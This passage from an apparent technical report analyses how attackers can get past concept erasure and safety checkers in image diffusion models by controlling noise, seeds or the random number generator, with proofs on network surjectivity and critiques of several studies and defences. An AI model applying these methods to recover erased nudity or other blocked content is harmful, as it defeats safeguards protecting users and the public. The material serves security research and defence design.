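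An attacker who can't fully control a random sampler can also raise their chance of success by reacting to its draws. Suppose the attacker wants the unrestricted toy model to produce AAA and may replace one token. The model draws A with probability 0.9 at each position. If the attacker has to choose the position in advance, the other two draws must both be A, which happens 81% of the time. If they can watch the draws and replace the first wrong one, they succeed whenever at most one draw is wrong, which happens 97.2% of the time.

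What an attacker needs also depends on whether they are the user. A user attacking a model on their own computer can choose the prompt, the noise and everything else, and needs only one combination that produces the harmful output they want. A third party attacks someone else's session, where the victim's prompt is part of the starting state. The third party can force the same output on every victim only if that output is reachable from every starting state. If they also have to fix their inputs before seeing the prompt, a single set of inputs has to work for all prompts, which is harder still.

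### A compromised random number generator

The study by You and colleagues concerns such a third party, an attacker who can run code in the victim's software environment, for instance through a malicious package or a tampered copy of the serving software. The attacker replaces the function that supplies random numbers, and the victim then runs an official, unmodified model without knowing about the change. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, with ten prompts and ten repetitions of each.

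They compared pictures with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the similarity was 1.00 in every trial. It stayed at 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eta raised to 0.2 and 0.5, because the attacker also controlled the noise at the later steps. With ordinary random numbers, the average similarity was about 0.18 for the two smaller models and 0.40 for SDXL.

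The perfect score shows only that a tampered library can deliver the same noise every time, since the same weights, prompt, settings and noise always give the same picture. It doesn't measure how freely an attacker can choose the picture. The attacker first has to find a noise tensor that produces the desired image under the expected prompt, and the similarity scores don't show how often such a tensor exists.

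You and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the user's prompt. Their results for an attacker who doesn't know the prompt, which come from 100 pairs of prompts at each guidance strength on Stable Diffusion 1.5, are much weaker:

| Guidance strength | Similarity with the attacker's noise | Similarity with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.279 | 0.066 |
| 3.0 | 0.256 | 0.091 |
| 7.5 | 0.222 | 0.109 |

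The attacker's noise clearly has an effect, but its margin over fresh noise roughly halves as guidance rises, from 0.213 to 0.113. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the attacker's noise scores 0.222, only a little above the same model's score of about 0.18 with ordinary noise in the main experiment. An attacker with this access can perhaps influence a picture's layout but can't control the whole picture.

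They also report that 98 to 100% of the pictures in a test with unsafe targets got past Stable Diffusion's safety checker. They don't report how many of those pictures were unsafe, and the checker should pass harmless ones. The same test lists cosine distances of 2.2 and 2.6 between prompts and pictures, although a cosine distance can't exceed 2. Both problems make this part of the study hard to rely on.

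The study's threat model is a larger problem, because an attacker who can replace library code controls far more than the noise. They could also change the prompt, switch off the safety checker, load other weights or return a stored picture. By the inclusion rule, their reachable set contains everything that noise control can reach, and because they can return any stored picture, it contains every possible image. The study therefore shows what noise control can do, but the attacker it assumes doesn't need to control the noise.

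Tampering with the noise makes such an attacker harder to catch, because the weights stay identical to the official release and an inspection of the model file finds nothing. You and colleagues call the attack inherently undetectable. Yet in their own demonstration, three separate runs of a prompt for a cat on a windowsill produced identical cats, which an attentive user would notice. (If only one particular prompt triggers the attack, only users of that prompt would see this.) They also recommend checking the behaviour of random number generators while the software runs, which would make little sense if the attack were undetectable.

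The defence by You et al. uses a quantum random number generator, which draws numbers from unpredictable physical processes. It reduced the similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.00 to 0.183, about the same as without an attack. But the defence both changes the source of the noise and passes the noise directly into the model, bypassing the compromised function. The bypass alone would probably have been enough. You et al. concede that random numbers from an ordinary processor or operating system also stop both versions of the attack, though they consider these sources less secure. They did not test ordinary trusted noise passed directly into the model, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

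Their security proof doesn't separate the two either. It shows that quantum noise has zero probability of matching a tensor that the attacker computed beforehand. This would protect against someone who has to guess the noise, but the attacker in this study replaces it. In the experiments, the software loaded the quantum numbers from a file before sampling, and an attacker who can run code on that machine could presumably replace the file too. The bypass, as described, also covers only the initial noise. When eta is above zero, the sampler still gets fresh noise from the compromised function at the later steps, so the attacker can choose up to 16,384 numbers at each of them.

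## Whether every output has some input that produces it

Counting dimensions showed that an attacker who controls only the guidance can't reach most latents, but one who sets the whole initial noise may be able to reach them all. In August 2025, Jiang and Haghtalab posted a proof that many common network designs are surjective. They apply it to diffusion and flow models with a deterministic sampler, and conclude that for any weights and any prompt, every latent has at least one initial noise that leads to it. If their argument is right, such a model is controllable on the set of all latents, and no retraining or concept erasure can change that while the architecture stays the same.

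### A correction of limited size

The idea is easiest to see with a single number. Take a function that passes its input through and adds a correction:

g(x) = x − 2 · tanh(x)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the correction always lies between −2 and 2. For any target y, the output is therefore too high at x = y + 2 and too low at x = y − 2. Since g has no jumps, it must equal y somewhere in between. If the target is 1, for example, the output is slightly above 1 at x = 3 and below 1 at x = −1, and it equals 1 at about x = 2.99. Some targets have several inputs. The inputs −1.92, 0 and 1.92 all produce the output 0.

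The argument fails if the correction added to the input x can grow as fast as x. For example, a correction of −x makes every output 0. The argument also fails if the correction is discontinuous. If the correction is 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x, no input produces 0.5.

### The same argument in many dimensions

When the target is made of 16,384 numbers, an output can't simply be "too high" or "too low", so the proof needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a solid ball into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was.

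Write the function as g(x) = x + h(x), where the correction h is continuous and its length never exceeds some number M. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) To produce a target y, we need an x for which x + h(x) = y, which is the same as

x = y − h(x)

The right-hand side, y − h(x), depends continuously on x and always lies within a distance M of y. It therefore maps the ball of radius M around y into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem some point x* in the ball satisfies x* = y − h(x*), which means g(x*) = y. This input is no further than M from the target.

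Many neural networks consist of blocks of this form, where each block adds its result to its own input through a residual connection. In most modern designs, the block first applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales its input to a standard average and spread. However large the input, the normalised version stays in a bounded region where a continuous function can't grow without limit, so some M exists whatever the rest of the block calculates. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective, because one can pick an input to the last block that produces the target, treat that input as the target for the block before it, and continue back to the first.

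Jiang and Haghtalab state many of their results in a weaker form. A design is "almost always surjective" if, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, the network reaches all outputs outside a set of measure zero. Layers that multiply by a matrix need this exception, because a matrix of zeros can only produce zero. A trained network's weights could be in the excluded set. Weights drawn at random from a continuum would almost surely avoid it, but training isn't a random draw, and the finitely many weights a computer can store also have measure zero together. The theorem on normalised blocks avoids this problem because it holds for all weights.

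### Through the sampler, step by step

A DDIM step has nearly the same form. Let r(t) = √((1 − a(t)) / a(t)), the ratio of noise to picture at time t. The two formulas for a denoising step, with eta at 0, then combine into

x(t′) / √a(t′) = x(t) / √a(t) − (r(t) − r(t′)) · ε̂

Each sampling step rescales the current state and subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise, ε̂. *Geometric proof of the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (2014) proves, for a different purpose, that an invertible linear map plus a bounded continuous correction is always surjective. The rescaling is an invertible linear map, so if the length of ε̂ never exceeds M, some state before the last step leads to the target latent, some earlier state leads to that one, and so on back to the initial noise.

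Adding up the steps gives a limit on how large this noise has to be. The ratio r falls from its starting value to 0, so the corrections add up to at most that starting value times M. Multiplying by √a, where a is the value of a(t) at the start, and writing |y| for the length of the target latent, we get

length of the required noise ≤ √a · |y| + √(1 − a) · M

This bound does not depend on the number of steps. Flow matching gives a similar result. Each of the K steps adds 1/K of a velocity, so the required noise lies within M of the target, where M is now the velocity's maximum length.

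Suppose a is 0.005, roughly the value for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary latents and ordinary initial noise both have a length of about 128, the square root of 16,384. If the predictions were also never longer than 128, each ordinary latent would have a noise of length 137 or less that produces it. Guidance weakens this bound. At a strength of 7.5, the guided prediction is 7.5 times the conditional one minus 6.5 times the unconditional one, so its length could in principle reach 14 · M, which raises the limit on the noise to about 1,800. In practice, the two predictions are usually similar, and the guided one is much shorter than 14 · M.

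The theorem covers latents, so an attacker still can't produce a picture that the image decoder doesn't output for any latent. This limit adds little safety, because developers train the decoder to reproduce ordinary photographs closely, and concept erasure edits the denoising network or the text encoder, not the decoder.

### Whether the prediction stays bounded

The result depends on the bound M. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that an image model's first layer is usually a normalisation, so the rest of the network receives only bounded inputs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts with a convolution, a layer that combines neighbouring numbers, but it normalises its data shortly before the final layer, which is enough to keep the output bounded. Without any normalisation, the premise can fail. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural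 Networks*, independently give a bounded correction as a sufficient condition for a residual block to be surjective, and note that this doesn't cover arbitrary residual networks with ReLU or GELU activations. For example, x + max(0, −x) is not surjective because it is never negative.

A perfect network would also break the premise. Suppose the training data contain only the numbers −1 and 1. The best estimate of the clean value, x̂, is a weighted average of the two, so it always lies between them. The last DDIM step outputs x̂, so no initial noise could produce an output of 3. The rest of the network's input is noise, so the correct noise prediction, ε̂, must grow with the input. If a is 0.99 before the last step and the state is 100, the correct ε̂ is about 990.

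A network whose predictions can't exceed 5 would leave nearly all of that noise in place and output about 100. Given a state of about 3.5, it would output 3. So for targets outside the range of the data, the theorem relies on the network making large errors, typically on noise unlike any in its training. The theorem doesn't show how well the network imitates its training data at ordinary noise levels.

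Whether every output is reachable also depends on the sampler. Some samplers clip x̂ to the range of valid pixel values at every step. If ε̂ is also bounded, the next state is the sum of two bounded terms, so large regions are unreachable and the proof no longer holds. Stable Diffusion's usual samplers don't clip the latent. Even without clipping, a network that predicts the clean image directly, with a normalisation before its last layer, can't produce arbitrarily large outputs.

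### How unusual the required noise is

Even if some input produces a given output, the sampler may practically never draw it. In 16,384 dimensions, the length of random noise is almost always between 125 and 131, and the chance of a length of 137 or more is below 10^−30. The bound gives only the maximum length, so many targets may need noise of ordinary length. But a noise tensor of ordinary length can still be atypical, because its numbers could form a pattern that random draws almost never contain.

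The probability is never exactly zero, though. The sampler is continuous, so if one noise leads into the interior of some region of latents, all sufficiently similar noises lead there too, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of falling among them. So if every latent is reachable, every region of latents with some volume has a positive probability even without an attacker, and controlling the noise adds no new regions. It lets the attacker produce on purpose an output that might otherwise take longer than the age of the universe to appear, much as setting the random draws did for the string CCC in the toy model.

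A real random number generator can't produce every possible Gaussian value. One standard method, supplied with 32-bit random numbers, can't return a value above about 6.7. The seed limits the possible noise further, because a given seed always produces the same tensor. An attacker who can supply the noise tensor directly avoids both limits.

The theorem no longer applies if a service draws the noise itself or checks any noise that a user supplies. Suppose the service accepts only tensors with a length between 125 and 131. A continuous function maps this closed and bounded set to a bounded set, so some latents are certainly unreachable. But with M at 128, the same sum over the steps excludes only latents longer than about 3,700. Ordinary latents have a length of about 128, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they are reachable, but this bound doesn't show that any of them is unreachable.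 A stricter check could also look for patterns in the noise, but the theory here gives no way to determine which patterns to reject.

### When each latent has exactly one noise

If the steps of a flow model become smaller and more numerous, the process approaches a continuous motion, in which the velocity depends on the position and the time:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

Suppose the velocities at any two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points. Then, by a standard theorem on differential equations, exactly one path passes through each point at each time. Each latent therefore comes from exactly one initial noise, which one can in principle find by following the path backwards from the latent. This argument doesn't require Brouwer's theorem or a bounded velocity.

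In the one-dimensional example, the function x − 2 · tanh(x) is a single step of length 1 with velocity −2 · tanh(x). It reaches the output 0 from three inputs because the step is long enough for paths to cross. In the continuous motion, only 0 leads to 0, and the output 1 comes from about 2.86 rather than the 2.99 that the single step requires. Four steps of length 1/4 are short enough to prevent crossings. According to Ding and colleagues, any residual block has a unique and stable inverse if moving the input by some distance always changes the correction by less than a fixed fraction of that distance. A flow-matching step of length 1/K meets this condition whenever L, the Lipschitz constant of the velocity, is less than K.

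A perfect model of the two-number data set would violate the condition on the velocity. It would have to send every positive noise value to 1 and every negative one to −1, so the velocity near zero would change more and more abruptly towards the end of sampling. A network with smooth layers and finite weights can't match this exactly, which is why real models can have an inverse even though the ideal one doesn't.

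Only one noise tensor produces a given latent, which somewhat limits an attacker who wants an exact copy of that latent, because a service might recognise the tensor as unusual. An attacker who wants any picture of some class has much more choice, because a harmful region of latents with nonzero volume corresponds to a region of initial noise that also has nonzero volume.

### Existence and the search for the input

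Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. For continuous functions in general, the search is hard. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that finding even an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard when the tolerance is a fixed constant and the number of dimensions can grow. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Three dimensions are enough for hardness if the required precision is extreme, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Finding inputs for functions of the form x + h(x) is also hard in general, because if h(x) = −f(x), an input that produces the output 0 is a fixed point of f.

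*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) gives another hardness result, one that seems closer to image generation. It shows that deciding whether any latent input to a four-layer ReLU network produces a given output is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. This doesn't apply to surjective networks, for which such an input always exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) has the same limitation in its hardness proof for "inversion resistance", the property that an output in some region reveals little about the input behind it. The proof relies on regions that no input reaches, and the paper leaves open the case where at least one input does.

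These results all concern the worst case and use functions built to be difficult, which trained networks are not. An attacker also needs to succeed only on some harmful targets. Where the steps are short enough to have a unique and stable inverse, the search can be easy. For example, to solve x − 0.5 · tanh(x) = y, an attacker can repeatedly replace a guess x with y + 0.5 · tanh(x). Each round at least halves the error, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of 1,000 or more. Jiang and Haghtalab likewise give little weight to worst-case hardness as a protection, and on the language model GPT-2 they found input vectors for all 45 texts they tried. The attacker must know the target, which matters more for a text with secret information than for a picture.

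### Designs that are not surjective

The theorem depends on the residual connection and the normalisation. Without them, some parts of a network can't produce every output. One example is softmax attention, the usual kind in language models, which outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current position and earlier ones. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for a positive-measure set of weights, there is a positive-measure set of outputs it can't produce.

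An example with two positions and one number at each shows that some outputs have no input that produces them. With suitable weights, the first output equals the first input, and the second output is an average of both inputs in which the second input counts for less the larger it is. For the first output to be 0, the first input must be 0. A second input of a then gives a second output of a / (e^(a²) + 1), which never exceeds 0.28, so no pair of inputs produces the outputs 0 and 1.

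Two-layer networks without a residual connection can also fail to produce every output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if all the weights leading to some output number are positive, that number can't fall below a fixed minimum. GELU has the same effect because it dips only slightly below zero. These weights form a set of positive measure, which is enough to disprove "almost always", but the set may be tiny. With 1,000 hidden units and random signs, the weights leading to a given output number would all be positive in one of 2^1,000 cases.

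Jiang and Haghtalab also state that two-layer networks with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of removing them, are almost always surjective if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. This is wrong as stated. With one input, two hidden units and a factor of 0.1, the network LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−x) equals 0.9|x|, which is never negative, and small changes to the weights don't make it surjective. A theorem in their appendix adds a condition that rules out this example. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem on normalised residual blocks, which is proved separately.

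### Tokens instead of vectors

Most language models consist of normalised residual blocks, so the theorem applies to their networks too. But it assumes the attacker can put any vector at any position in the text. A user can send only tokens, and the model looks up the vector for each one in a fixed table. Prompts up to a given length can therefore reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly cover attacks through prompts on models that generate one token at a time, and suggest this limitation might be reassuring.

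They also prove that when the network generates in two steps, with its first output vector becoming its next input, some pairs of output vectors are unreachable for any weights, even if the attacker can choose every vector in the prompt. The residual connections pass each position's vector through, and all the blocks together can move it by at most some distance C. The second output vector is therefore always within C of the first, so the network cannot produce a pair that is further apart.

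This offers little reassurance about harmful text. A real language model feeds back the table's vector for the token it has drawn, not its own output vector. If C is larger than the distances between token vectors, the limit needn't exclude any pair of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that a network can fail to be surjective because it can't produce some harmless outputs, while all the harmful ones remain reachable.

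Work on the internal states of language models confirms that prompts occupy little of the continuous space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that different prompts lead to different hidden states. This is compatible with surjectivity because Jiang and Haghtalab allow any vectors as inputs, while prompts form a discrete set. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied activation steering, in which someone with access to the running model adds a fixed vector to its activations. They proved that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. Even if someone designs the added vector to create a match at one position, the match almost surely fails at the next. They also searched for matching prompts on three widely used models and found none.

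Mishra and colleagues conclude that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but their proof covers only exact activations. Greedy decoding maps a whole region of activations to the same token, so a prompt whose activations are only close to the steered ones can produce the same text. They are right, however, that a successful attack on the activations doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

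An attacker who can choose vectors freely still can't make every token the most likely one. A token's logit is the dot product of the network's final vector and the token's own vector. If three tokens had the one-dimensional vectors −1, 0 and 1, a final value of b would give the logits −b, 0 and b, so the middle token could never be more likely than both of the others. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore limit their claim to tokens whose vectors separate them from the others. They say that surjectivity can make such a token arbitrarily likely, but GPT-2 normalises the final vector once more before computing the logits, which caps the vector's length and therefore the token's probability.

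### Robots

Jiang and Haghtalab extend their result to a robot controller that chooses each action based on its observations and earlier actions. Unlike the two-step text generator, the controller receives a new input at every step. An attacker who controls the observations can choose the first one to produce the desired first action, then choose each later one based on what has already happened. Almost any sequence of actions therefore has some sequence of observations that causes it.

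Here "observation" means the vectors that enter the network. Carrying out such an attack through a camera would require a real scene that the robot's image processing turns into those vectors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. The proof also doesn't account for how the robot's own movements change what its camera records next.

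## Control of the noise in image models

If the surjectivity theorem applies to an image model, someone who sets the initial noise can in principle still make the model produce pictures of a concept that has been erased from it. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right noise, though, and that noise might look so strange that a service could easily reject it. Researchers can search for it by inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from a finished picture, adding predicted noise at each step instead of removing it. This produces an initial noise from which the model approximately reproduces the picture.

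### Recovering pictures from erased models

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (December 2024), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues applied inversion to erased models, eight months before Jiang and Haghtalab posted their proof. They used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which one of nine erasure methods had removed one of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes or tench (a fish). For each picture of an erased concept, they computed an initial noise and ran the erased model from it, with the picture's caption as the prompt. To do the same, an attacker would need the model's weights and a picture to start from.

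The models reproduced the pictures closely. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how well a copy matches an original, was above 25 decibels for every method and concept. At 25 decibels, a typical error is about 14 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. For nudity, the ratio was about 34 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 levels, and a detector found nudity in every reconstruction.

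Editing the weights to erase a concept made almost no difference to these results. On the nudity pictures, the original model reached 34.21 decibels and the eight erased models reached between 34.05 and 34.32, so by this measure erasure did not hinder an attacker who controls the noise. The results do not show whether the edited models retain the concept, because the attacker has to supply the picture.

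Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten different noises for each of five pictures per concept, by starting the search from unrelated photographs. The copies were somewhat worse, at 23 to 30 decibels. Finding several noises for one picture is compatible with each latent having exactly one noise, because the copies differed slightly and the image decoder turns many different latents into nearly the same picture. The noises were also more alike than independent random noises would be. Their average cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, was between 0.6 and 0.8, while the distance between two independent random noises of this size is almost always between 0.97 and 1.03.

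In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how often an erased concept comes back, rather than how exact the copy is. They used three methods to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then checked the new pictures with an object detector.

| Pictures showing the erased concept | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, prompt names the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
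| Noise inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Naming the concept in the prompt made the inverted noise less effective, although the rate with noise from the erased model stayed above 50%. This is probably because the erasure methods mainly change how the network responds to the concept's name, and an empty prompt doesn't trigger that response. An empty prompt also makes the two predictions in the guidance formula identical, so guidance has no effect.

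The bottom row describes an attacker who has the original public model but not the erased model's weights, and who can submit a noise tensor. For UCE, this attacker did as well as one who had the erased model's weights. Hiding those weights therefore offers little protection if the original model is public and the service accepts noise from its users.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence that, at one sampling step, finds the regions of the latent that the network associates with the erased concept and overwrites them with fresh random noise. With this defence, an empty prompt and noise from the erased model still produced the concept in 35% of pictures for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE. An attacker who writes the sampler can leave this step out.

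The erasure methods may still differ in how much they remove. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which inversion restores an erased concept in a model edited with ESD, but much less faithfully in one edited with MACE, another erasure method. The paper calls the ESD case short-term forgetting and the MACE case long-term forgetting. Its recovery rates for a larger set of methods come from training a small add-on to the weights, so they don't measure what an attacker could recover by controlling only the noise.

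Making an erased concept harder to restore by retraining doesn't seem to make pictures of it harder to reach through the noise. In the experiments on nudity by Polowczyk and colleagues, AdvUnlearn, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands resisted retraining much better than ESD did, but Rusanovsky and colleagues reconstructed nudity equally well from all five.

### Likelihood measures only length

Rusanovsky and colleagues expected that if a concept had really been erased from a model, the model would produce it only from improbable noise. They calculated the likelihood of each recovered noise, and of noises recovered from ordinary photographs, under the standard Gaussian distribution. They then measured how far each group's likelihoods lay from those of random noise and divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the concept requires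 noise no more unusual than other subjects do, and a successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest ratio they report for their main experiment is 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. When they searched for several noises per picture, the ratio reached 6.57, for Van Gogh's style.

The original model gives similar ratios, which suggests that the ratios mostly depend on the kind of picture. Its ratio was 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench, even though Rusanovsky and colleagues treat a ratio below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the erased model. A ratio can also look normal when both distances are large. After Scissorhands erased nudity, the ratio was 0.80, but the noises for nudity were about 7 times as far from random noise as in the original model, and those for ordinary photographs were about 12 times as far.

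The larger problem is the likelihood itself. For a noise z made of D numbers, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is

−log p(z) = (D/2) · log(2π) + |z|²/2

This formula depends on z only through its length, |z|. Random noise usually has a length of about 128, which gives a value of about 23,250. Any other tensor of that length gets the same value, whatever pattern its numbers form. Ordinary latents have about the same length, so a finished, noise-free picture would pass as likely initial noise.

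Rusanovsky and colleagues compared distributions instead of looking for the highest likelihood, because a tensor of zeros has the highest likelihood of all, about 15,000 on this scale (lower is more likely), but produces a poor picture. The comparison still tests only the noise's length. To check their method, they cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The noise scored 23,890, against 23,050 for the intact picture, which they took as evidence that the measure works. By the formula, the two noises have lengths of about 133 and 126. The first is too long for random noise, but neither number can be used to tell whether the noise contains the outline of a church.

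Inverted noise often contains such outlines. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) compared inverted noise with random noise in seven image models and found that neighbouring numbers in the inverted noise were correlated. In SDXL, the 20 strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.155, against 0.036 for random noise. In DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, they averaged 0.498 against 0.039, and the shapes of objects were visible in the noise. Smooth areas such as sky produced noise with too little variation. The inversion method that Rusanovsky and colleagues mainly used reduced the correlations in SDXL only slightly, so their inverted noise probably contained similar patterns.

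### What a better test would look at

A better test must examine both the individual numbers and their arrangement. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) combines two kinds of measurement. The first uses moments, which are the averages of the numbers' powers. In standard Gaussian noise, the numbers average 0, their squares 1, their cubes 0 and their fourth powers 3. A check on the noise's length tests only the average of the squares.

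The second measurement uses the power spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's energy is in slow changes from one number to the next and how much is in rapid ones. Independent random numbers have equal energy at all frequencies, apart from chance variation, while a visible shape adds energy at some frequencies.

Two artificial tensors show why a test needs to check both the moments and the spectrum. A tensor with half its entries set to 1 and the other half to −1 has a length of exactly 128, but its fourth powers average 1 instead of 3, so checking the moments detects it. Sorting the numbers in random noise from smallest to largest leaves every moment unchanged but moves most of the energy into the lowest frequencies, so only checking the spectrum detects the change.

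Hwang and colleagues shuffle the numbers before computing the spectrum, since shuffling leaves genuine noise statistically unchanged. A service trying to detect an attacker's noise should skip this step, because shuffling the sorted tensor would make it look like ordinary noise.

Even a good test would mainly stop careless attackers, because noise can apparently lead to a chosen picture without containing an obvious trace of it. Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the first 4% of the inversion steps with random noise to make inverted noise more useful for editing pictures. In SDXL, this lowered the correlation from 0.16 to 0.09, compared with 0.08 for random noise, and raised the average reconstruction error only from 0.03 to 0.04. They used models without erased concepts, but the technique doesn't depend on that.

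### Ordinary seeds

Testing the noise cannot help if ordinary random noise already brings the concept back. The experiment described at the start of this report, in which new seeds produced nudity in 7% of pictures from a model edited with ESD, was part of a larger comparison by Komaei Koma and colleagues. They ran the 200 prompts with 20 seeds each, producing 4,000 pictures for every protection they tested. They summarise the result as nearly 1,000 pictures that still showed nudity, but the number ranged from 88 for SalUn to 3,245 for FMN (Forget-Me-Not), compared with 3,408 for the original model. SalUn reduced nudity the most, but it also made pictures less realistic and matched harmless prompts less well.

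They also report that new seeds brought nudity back in up to 55% of pictures for prompts that had passed with the benchmark's seed. The 55% is for FMN, which had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, so it comes from only 48 prompts and from a model that had hardly erased anything. For the other weight-editing methods, the rate was between 1% and 25%.

With ESD, 14% of the pictures from the benchmark's seed showed nudity, compared with 12.75% over the 20 seeds, so that seed didn't understate the failure rate. One seed can therefore give a fair estimate of how often a model fails, but a list of safe prompts compiled from it will include many that fail with other seeds.

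Choosing the seed lets an attacker keep trying and reproduce a result, but it doesn't make new outputs possible. Suppose the attacker repeatedly picks a random prompt from those that passed the ESD test and runs it with a new seed until nudity appears. At 7% per picture, this takes 14 pictures on average, or about a minute at 3 to 5 seconds each. Anyone with the same model and settings can then reproduce the picture from the prompt and the seed. The attacker doesn't need gradients, weights or an example picture. A visitor who can only press "generate" again has the same chance per picture, but can't reproduce the result on demand.

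### Training on the noises that fail

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models to erase a concept. Most methods draw random noises, generate pictures from them and adjust the weights to suppress the concept. Later in training, few of these noises still produce the concept, so most updates have little to correct. Training for longer can damage the model's other abilities.

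Their remedy concentrates the training on the noises that still trigger the concept. Let A(z) be a classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the picture from noise z shows the concept, and let Z be the average of A over random noises. Ideally, they would draw the training noises from the distribution

U(z) = N(z) · A(z) / Z

where N is the usual Gaussian density. A noise that triggers the concept is more likely to appear under U than under N, and a safe one less likely. They can't sample from U directly, because the classifier needs a finished picture to score each noise and the scores change as the weights do. Instead, they draw 20 ordinary noises, score the resulting pictures and weight each noise by A divided by the batch average. To save computation, they train only on the four with the highest weights.

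For example, suppose one noise scores 0.9, another 0.5 and the other 18 score 0.02 each. The average is 0.088, so the weights are about 10.2, 5.7 and 0.2. Ordinary erasure training would give all 20 the same weight.

They added this to four existing methods and judged the results with a classifier that had played no part in the training:

| Method | Nudity with new seeds, before | After | Pictures with nudity out of 4,000, before | After |
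|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7% | 2% | 510 | 201 |
| ACE | 4% | 0.5% | 491 | 60 |
| EAP | 25% | 10% | 1,142 | 638 |
| Receler | 12% | 6% | 693 | 326 |

The percentages for prompts that had passed the first test fell by 67.2% on average. Human judgements of 2,000 pictures per method closely matched the classifier's results. Picture quality, on the usual measure of realism, improved slightly for ESD and Receler and worsened slightly for ACE and EAP. The remedy also lowered failure counts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

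With the best result in the table, someone who tries seeds at random must generate an average of 200 pictures to succeed, up from 25. Generating 200 pictures takes 10 to 17 minutes on one graphics card. The change would greatly help a service that limits each user to a few pictures a day, but it would hardly hinder an attacker with their own copy of the model. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that very rare triggering noises may remain and that they haven't certified removal in the worst case. Where the surjectivity theorem applies, the remedy can make these noises rarer but can't eliminate them.

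### Searching with gradients

Someone who has the weights can improve the noise a little at a time, using the gradient of a score for the finished picture, instead of trying random seeds until one works. Unlike inversion, which requires an example of the desired picture, this requires only a way of scoring pictures.

Researchers developed this technique, called noise optimisation, for harmless purposes. *D-Flow* (2024) describes it for flow models. The weights stay frozen, the user defines a loss for the finished sample, and the method differentiates through the whole sampling process to find a starting noise that gives a low loss. *Dflow-SUR* (2025) applies the technique to aerodynamic design. Each search starts from one random noise, so engineers who want varied designs have to run several searches. ReNO optimises the noise of one-step image models. According to Hwang and colleagues, it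 aligns pictures with a score better than multi-step models do, because the noise has a much clearer effect on the final picture.

Optimising the noise can compete with retraining the model. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) reports state-of-the-art scores on several measures of picture quality and preference without changing the weights. Gradients greatly enlarge the budgeted reachable set because they guide the search to pictures that random seeds would almost never produce. However, these studies optimised harmless properties, so they don't measure how often the same search would recover an erased concept.

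The main difficulty is reward hacking, in which the search finds pictures that score well but look wrong. *MIRA* (2025) describes typical results as unnatural, with high contrast and too much colour. An attacker who tunes the noise against a nudity detector faces the same problem. The usual remedy is to keep the noise close to what a random generator would produce. Hwang and colleagues did this on FLUX, whose latent has 65,536 numbers, by constraining the noise's moments and spectrum. Their method prevented reward hacking, and its images scored higher for beauty and for matching the prompt than those from earlier ways of constraining the noise.

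This makes it hard for a service to screen the noise its users submit. The measurements that could expose crude inverted noise can also help an optimiser find noise that passes the screening and still produces the desired picture. *MIRA* proves that two noises can be close together while the distributions of images they lead to are far apart, so even a small permitted change to random noise may have a large effect. A service can avoid the problem by drawing the noise itself and not letting users choose the seed, so that they can only sample repeatedly.

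## Control of guidance, schedule and intermediate states in image models

A service that draws the initial noise itself may still let users set the guidance strength, the number of steps or the image sampling starts from. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also overwrite the latent at any step.

### Guidance strength

If u is the unconditional prediction and c the conditional one, the guided prediction is u + w · (c − u), where w is the guidance scale. A negative w reverses the sign of the c − u term, which pushes the image away from the prompt.

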